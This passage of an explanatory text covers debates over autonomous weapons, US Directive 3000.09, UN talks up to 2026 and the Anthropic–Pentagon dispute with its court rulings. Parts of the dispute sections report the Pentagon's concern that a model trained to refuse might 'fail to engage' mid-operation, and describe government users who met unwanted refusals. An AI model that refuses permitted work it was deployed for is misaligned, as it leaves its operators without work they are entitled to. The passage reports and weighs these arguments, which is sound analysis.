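Sparrow's argument was about accountability. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers can say they warned the army that it might make mistakes, the commander can say he neither ordered nor foresaw the attack, and nobody can usefully punish the aircraft. Defenders of the weapons answer that a commander who launches something without knowing what it will attack is reckless. That answer applies to an officer who ignored warnings, but not to one who relied on honest test results. A parliament could decide in advance who is responsible, as Britain has done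 for self-driving cars. But the victims of a weapon are usually foreigners, who have little influence over the parliament that would pass the law.

Heyns and Asaro also objected that a machine violates the dignity of the people it kills, even if it kills the right ones, because nobody has considered whether they should die. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that Egypt's representative made a similar point at the UN in 2023, saying that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill. Weizenbaum had reasoned this way about machine judges. But an artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider individuals either, so the argument may condemn more of ordinary warfare than its supporters intend. It is most persuasive against weapons that pick out people and hardly applies to one that attacks an unattended radar.

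A weapon that obeyed every law could still make wars more likely. The UN resolution that Egypt supported mentions an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer warned in 2017 that two armies' systems might react to each other faster than people could follow. They compared this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs helped push American share prices down by about 9% before prices recovered most of the loss within the hour. Nobody can halt two armies the way an exchange can halt trading. However, a government may react more calmly to losing a machine than to losing a crew. In June 2019 Donald Trump called off a strike on Iran, saying that killing 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone.

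### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He reasoned that a robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself, does not feel fear or anger, and could report crimes that its cameras record. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

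He also cited the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew expected an attack and reported that the plane was descending towards them, but the ship's computer showed it climbing.

With Army funding, Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack a robot proposes:

1. It blocks the attack if it would break any rule on a list drawn from the laws of war.
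2. It blocks the attack unless the robot's orders call for it.
3. It estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or firing position that would reduce it.
4. It blocks the attack if the remaining harm is too great for the importance of the target.

In a simulation based on a real 2006 incident, the governor blocked a drone from attacking Taliban fighters at a funeral because they were standing in a cemetery.

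Sharkey objected that the simulation assumed away most of the problem, because the governor was given the facts that the men were Taliban and that the place was a cemetery. A real robot would have to establish both from its sensors. *Losing Humanity* added that a machine without anger also lacks mercy. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a dictator with robots would not have to worry about such refusals.

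The record of existing weapons doesn't settle the matter. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile, and the Patriot crew, with little time to question this, believed it. The *Vincennes* crew had made the opposite mistake, disbelieving a computer that was right. Nobody has published a trial that shows which mistake would be more common if robots replaced soldiers.

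Arkin agreed that robots could not yet do what he hoped. He supported a moratorium until they could, and expected armies to use them at first only for narrow tasks alongside soldiers. He is fairly close to his critics on present weapons, but they disagree about whether a robot that passed the test should be allowed to kill. Arkin thinks such a robot would save civilians, so using it might even be a duty. Heyns and Asaro think the test leaves out what is wrong with letting a robot kill.

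### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. The report can't have prompted the directive, because a Pentagon group led by Paul Scharre had already drafted it. The Pentagon was also not trying to keep autonomy out of its weapons. A few months earlier, its science advisers had urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time.

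The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It treats a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator, even if somebody is watching it and can stop it. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, and it exempts three groups of weapons from senior review:

- *Semi-autonomous weapons*, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
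- Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. Patriot batteries fit this description.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, which could include some kinds of jamming.

Three senior officials must approve any other autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and before it enters service. They are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy, and the under secretary for either research or acquisition. They check, among other things, that the weapon has passed a legal review, that it keeps to the area and period the commander intended, and that it stops or requests further instructions if it cannot. Before it enters service, they also check that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. The deputy secretary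 of defense can waive the three officials' review "in cases of urgent military need".

The directive also requires that all these weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define that phrase, and American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. An officer who checks a valley, finds only enemy tanks there and launches a weapon to hunt them may have exercised enough judgment, though nobody approves the individual attacks. The directive therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor always requires a human in the loop.

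Few outsiders can say how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. According to Human Rights Watch, a spokesman said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and in 2023 an official declined to say whether that had changed. The Pentagon may have had no weapons that required the review, or it may have placed the doubtful ones in an exempt category.

The Pentagon's 2023 revision changed the policy only a little. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it turned a vague process into a usable procedure, with a flowchart, but added no major new limits. Human Rights Watch welcomed the requirement to keep attacks within an intended area. It also noted that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control", a word American diplomats had often opposed in international talks.

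### One weapon under two standards

Campaigners prefer the term *meaningful human control*, which the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013 and many governments have since adopted. Under Article 36's definition, the people using a weapon need a predictable machine, good information about the target and its surroundings, and enough time to judge and intervene. The definition also requires that somebody be accountable for the result. No definition has official status, so governments that use the phrase may disagree about what it requires.

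A *loitering munition*, a small drone that circles while searching for a target and then crashes into it, shows how the two standards differ. The same drone can fall into different categories depending on its orders.

| Orders | Directive 3000.09 | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Follow and hit the truck that the operator has marked on a screen | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Yes, if the operator had time to judge what the truck was |
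| Find and hit one particular column of tanks | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Probably, while the column stays together and away from civilians |
| Hit any tank of a certain model in an area | Autonomous, senior review unless waived | Only with tight limits on area and time, and perhaps a way to call the drone back |
| Hit any armed person in an area | Autonomous, senior review unless waived | No, according to most campaigners |

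The third order falls outside the semi-autonomous category because a type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group under the directive. But the second order can come to resemble the third. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a swarm of drones sent after a tank formation that scatters during the 20 minutes before they arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation.

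Time matters because the operator's knowledge goes out of date. If an officer establishes that there is no civilian vehicle within 20 km, a bus travelling at 60 km/h can't reach the area in the first 20 minutes. But if the weapon loiters for two hours, a bus could arrive from 120 km away. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of these weapons probably "will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". The directive also addresses time and area, but it lets commanders set the limits. A treaty based on meaningful human control could set some of them in law.

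Neither standard guarantees careful judgment, even when an operator approves each target. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said the program was a database that helps analysts. If the report is accurate, the weapons would still be semi-autonomous under the American definition, because a person selected every target. Critics could still object under the standard of meaningful human control, because 20 seconds leaves little time for judgment.

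It is also hard for anyone else to tell what orders a drone had. UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating forces in Libya without needing a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. Just Security describes the V2U drone, which Russia first used in February 2025, as reportedly able to find and attack targets without an operator. Wreckage can show what a drone's software could do, but it may not show how the army had set it. Inspectors checking treaty compliance would have the same problem.

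### The blinding laser precedent

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

In October 1995, the members nevertheless agreed to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. No army had used such lasers widely, though a Chinese company was marketing one and the United States was developing several. Campaigners often cite this ban because it shows that governments can prohibit a weapon under the same treaty and consensus rule before it spreads.

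Autonomy is also harder to ban than blinding lasers were. Armies gave up very little in 1995, since they kept their lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, and the Pentagon had decided against blinding lasers shortly before the vote. Software can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and military planners expect a great deal from it. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so drones are far more useful if they can finish an attack alone.

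When governments failed to reach consensus on other weapons, those that wanted a ban negotiated separate treaties, against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

### From 2014 to the 2026 deadline

The convention's members held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal group of governmental experts. The group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The members' five-yearly review conference ended in December 2021 without a mandate to negotiate.

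In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. That November, the convention's members only told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", by consensus and without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this committed the convention to low ambition for three years.

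The experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised their draft after each session. In September 2025 they argued about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The phrase combines the American term with the campaigners' term and defines neither. At the same session, 42 states delivered a joint statement on moving to negotiations.

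### What governments agreed in 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day. The report contains elements for an instrument, including a description of the weapons concerned. An earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to the American definition.

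The agreement covered less than the shared wording suggests. In a transcript published by the UN, Turkey said that the words "control" and "human judgment" created no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war, and it rejected the text as a basis for a binding treaty. The Red Cross thought the draft captured much of the discussion but wanted two additions, described in ICRC (2026). One would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The other would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A machine can recognise a tank much more easily than a house that is a military target only because a sniper is using it.

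On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, in which all UN members discuss disarmament, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The United States had supported the committee's 2023 resolution, but that resolution asked only for a report and governments' views.

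The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations on rules. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision. The experts will meet again in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol.

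The main positions before and during the conference were these:

- The United States proposed a five-year process in October, leading to an instrument that would not be binding. It has argued for years for voluntary commitments over new law.
- Russia opposed binding rules. It also fought over procedure to keep the European Union from condemning the war in Ukraine at the conference, according to *Excélsior*.
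- China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, called this a calculated ambiguity.
- More than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty, by Stop Killer Robots' count. The campaign wants to ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the others.
- The Red Cross wanted an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and regretted that the conference had not agreed one. Besides its ban on targeting people, it seeks a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict.

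Reports differ on who prevented a stronger outcome. In Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), campaigners blame mainly Russia, but also the United States. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds Israel, and reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on the subject, had also named India as a key opponent in September, although India did not vote against the October resolution. Stop Killer Robots told the Turkish broadcaster Anews that the organisers kept campaigners and other observers out of many discussions. Few outsiders therefore know who objected to which words. The votes and proposals of the United States and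 Russia show that both opposed negotiating binding rules, but not which of them, if either, would have given way alone.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The experts must now write an instrument, whereas before they only collected elements for one. But either the United States or Russia can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

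Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. A treaty made there would probably be stricter, but the states that build most of these weapons could stay out of it. The mine treaty persuaded many countries to destroy their stocks. However, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave that treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

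### American policy in 2026

While diplomats discussed limits, the Pentagon was preparing to use more autonomy. In April 2026 it approved a new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg News described it in June, in a report carried by NDTV. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions, but the armed forces are expected to move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would be a change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The document also says that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

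The passage is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and says that AI poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas". It keeps commanders responsible for obeying the laws of war and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That is a stronger promise than Directive 3000.09 makes, and officials could withdraw the promise without changing any rule.

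On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent obtained a memo of 30 November with the timetable and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October. Creating it fully requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act. The command is meant to supply large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons, many of which may have human pilots. But an army with far more drones than pilots will have a strong reason to let the drones choose targets.

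Some members of Congress want firmer rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put the directive's review process and its standard of human judgment into law. The bill partly explains the standard by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and would create a command for robotic systems. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

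A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. The directive had become politically sensitive the previous winter, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. By early December the Pentagon had not announced a new version, and the 2023 version was still the latest available to the public.

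## Companies that limit military use of their AI

Governments have not agreed on binding limits for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them. Companies that supply AI can also set limits by refusing to provide it for certain uses. Google set such a limit in 2018, after its employees protested, and dropped it in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two limits on their military use. The Pentagon excluded the company from defence work, and two courts disagreed about whether that was lawful.

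### Google and Project Maven

Military drones record far more video than analysts can watch. In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to find vehicles, people and other objects in its drone footage and mark them for an analyst. Google supplied some of the image recognition. When the news site Gizmodo revealed this in March 2018, Google said the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

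More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that once Google delivered the software, the military could easily use it to help with both. They warned that the contract would damage Google's reputation and make recruiting harder. They also argued that similar work by Microsoft and Amazon did not excuse the contract, because Google could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to somebody else. They asked Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology".

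Peter Asaro, the campaigner against autonomous weapons, helped write an open letter supporting the Google employees, which hundreds of academics signed. Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy defense secretary, complained that the employees thought about the lives the software might help take but not those it might save. He had a point, since an analyst who overlooks a family in the footage may cause their deaths. But the employees had not claimed that Maven would do more harm than good. Most of their letter was about whether Google should take part in war at all.

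On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended the following year.

### Google's principles and their revision

A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google would not build weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The weapons rule might not have excluded Maven, because Google could have argued that the principal purpose of sorting video is not to injure anyone. But that October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

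On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of things it would not build. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not rule out any particular product.

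The first reason is weak because the old rule was about a product's purpose, and a general-purpose technology can still go into a product with a forbidden purpose. The second is a serious argument for arming democracies, but it would have been just as good in 2018. Google's view of the competition had changed since then. The company could withdraw its promise without anyone's consent because it had made the promise to itself.

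Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became its main software supplier, and in 2024 a US Central Command official said Maven had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic had obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development among the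 permitted uses. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

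Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mistakes could be grave, but he did not object to such weapons in principle and said they might one day prove critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible practices that "existing law was not written to address". For example, agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. The French had feared something similar from SAFARI in 1974. A more reliable model would remove his objection about weapons but make this kind of surveillance easier.

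The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use. However, in the targeting doctrine it approved that April, it acknowledged that future wars might require completely autonomous systems.

### The designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He said he would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to prioritise defence needs, if the company did not agree to all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

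The next afternoon Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, and that no one doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, sent him draft contract language and wrote, "we are very close here".

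Hegseth had used two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Anthropic could challenge his use of the first law, usually called section 3252, in an ordinary federal court, and it chose the one in San Francisco. Challenges under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), go to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. A company has 60 days to petition that court, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

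The early rulings favored different sides. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her remark that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". The United States was then at war with Iran and was still using Claude in its bombing campaign.

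### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. She held that the section is aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

She also examined the Pentagon's reasons, set out in a four-page memo by Michael. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could do neither, and the government did not rebut it. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot see its prompts, alter it or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to use it. The limits on surveillance and weapons existed only in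 the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means on the models the Pentagon was using.

The government then argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin found that the real change was Anthropic's public criticism of the government. The two limits had been in place for about two years without anyone calling the company a risk, and Michael complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national defence days before he called it a threat. Lin wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She concluded that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had violated its right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

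The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

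FASCSA refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude as manipulation because the training builds in refusals. The majority did not require a bad motive. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law depends on what a supplier does to a product, not on why.

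The opinion relied on two incidents that Lin had also discussed. In the first, Claude refused requests from government users. Lin identified them as Centers for Disease Control staff using the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The second began when an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but the majority thought the episode had left officials unsure what Claude would do. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training, the department could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic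 Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Henderson argued that Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and had not been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

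### Why the courts could disagree

Most of the difference comes from the two laws.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by Congress | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The general phrase at the end of the list | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | San Francisco, then the Ninth Circuit on appeal | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

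The majority said that the rulings could stand together for this reason. But under its reading, every developer manipulates its models, because every developer trains them to refuse some requests. "Any person" widens the group who may pose a risk, but it does not settle what they must do to pose one, and the words before "otherwise manipulate" mostly describe hostile acts. The best reply is that a commander whose system stops working is in the same danger whether or not the supplier meant well.

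The courts also disagreed about the constitution, and the laws do not explain why. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions, and that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough. Lin had more to judge, including Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban. Doubts about whether Claude would work in combat could explain why the Pentagon removed it from its own systems, but they hardly explain why Hegseth's ban should stop an Army boot supplier from using Claude to write advertisements.

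Neither court has to follow the other, so both rulings stand for now. Other agencies may use Claude, and military contractors may use it only outside their Pentagon work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by all the D.C. Circuit's active judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the full court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings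 for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its product. In an email to Michael that January, Amodei wrote that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and not from doubts about the military's expertise. On this view, the limit on weapons is like a crane's maximum load, which the manufacturer sets because it knows when the arm will bend, even though the builder knows more about the job. A language model can misread a scene in ways its developers do not foresee, and if nobody approves each attack, the mistake may not be noticed until after the attack.

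The comparison works less well for surveillance, because there Anthropic was making a judgment about civil liberties, a subject in which an AI company has no special expertise.

The government's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss the managers of a private company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, made this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but not that it may become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If they did say this, the officers' objection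 is understandable, because a missile might arrive before anyone at Anthropic answered the call.

Testing cannot rule out either the Pentagon's fear that a model will refuse an order at a bad moment or Anthropic's fear that it will unexpectedly attack the wrong people. Katsas took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of an over-constrained model shutting down and making an operation fail. The Pentagon can try a model on thousands of prompts before using it, but David Parnas's objection to missile defence software applies here too, since nobody can rehearse every situation a war will produce.

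The accountability argument is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to call the company a security threat, because a supplier that loses the contract no longer has any veto.

### NSPM-11 and the other suppliers

In June 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy in NSPM-11, the same memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. It applies to the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. A law firm's summary published by Mondaq describes what it means for AI contractors:

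- Contracts must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system on which the government relies.
- AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test them for reliability and security.
- Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy.
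- Agencies must adapt AI from many suppliers, which makes them less dependent on any one of them.

The memorandum also forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This ban is narrower than Anthropic's limit, which was meant to cover lawful surveillance too. It is unclear whether the memorandum's first rule prohibits a model that has been trained to refuse certain tasks. Lin's findings imply that Anthropic already complied with that rule, because it could not interfere with an installed model. But under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, training a model to refuse might count as preventing use.

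Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI's models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules, and Directive 3000.09 does not always require a person to approve an attack. OpenAI relied more on practical safeguards, running the models only in the cloud with its own safety filters and cleared staff. Amodei dismissed such a "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees. The filters could matter more than he allowed. But they also give OpenAI a way to stop its system that Anthropic did not have, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated reason for excluding Anthropic.

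In April *The Information* reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly says that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Hundreds of Google employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified work, but this time he did not agree.

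### What a refusal can achieve

Neither refusal delayed the Pentagon for long. Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, and MeriTalk reports that the department was installing OpenAI's and Google's models on classified networks with little disruption. Similarly, when scientists pledged in the 1980s to refuse missile defence money, other people did the work.

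If another supplier can step in, the value of refusing depends on the reason for it. The Google employees did not want to take part in war, and a company can stay out by itself. Anthropic also wanted to prevent unreliable weapons, but its refusal could make them more likely if a less careful supplier replaced it. The 2018 letter offered a way to avoid taking part in war but no way to prevent unreliable weapons.

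A company's refusal has more effect when the customer cannot easily replace its product. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and kept using it in a war after calling it a risk. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, while the Pentagon was still removing the older ones. But a company keeps this advantage only until competitors catch up, and NSPM-11 is designed to shorten that period.

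Suppliers could also refuse together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though their employers had signed, or were about to sign, contracts without Anthropic's limits. The designation makes joint refusal less likely, because other companies can see that they may lose much more than one contract. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

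The dispute gave the public an unusually detailed record of what the Pentagon asked for and what a supplier thought its models could not safely do. Congress could use that record to write the two limits into law for every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid them by buying elsewhere. A law would also meet the government's objection that elected officials should make such decisions, though they might reject the limits.

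## Calls to slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

Google's and Anthropic's refusals had little effect on the Pentagon because it could buy AI from somebody else. Efforts to slow AI development face a similar difficulty, since rivals may overtake a company that pauses. Between 2023 and 2026, scientists, campaigners and eventually developers made five prominent appeals for restraint. Several governments have made rules on how the largest developers must handle risk, but none has yet limited the pace of development. In 2026, two of the largest developers paused some of their own work.

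### What each appeal asked for

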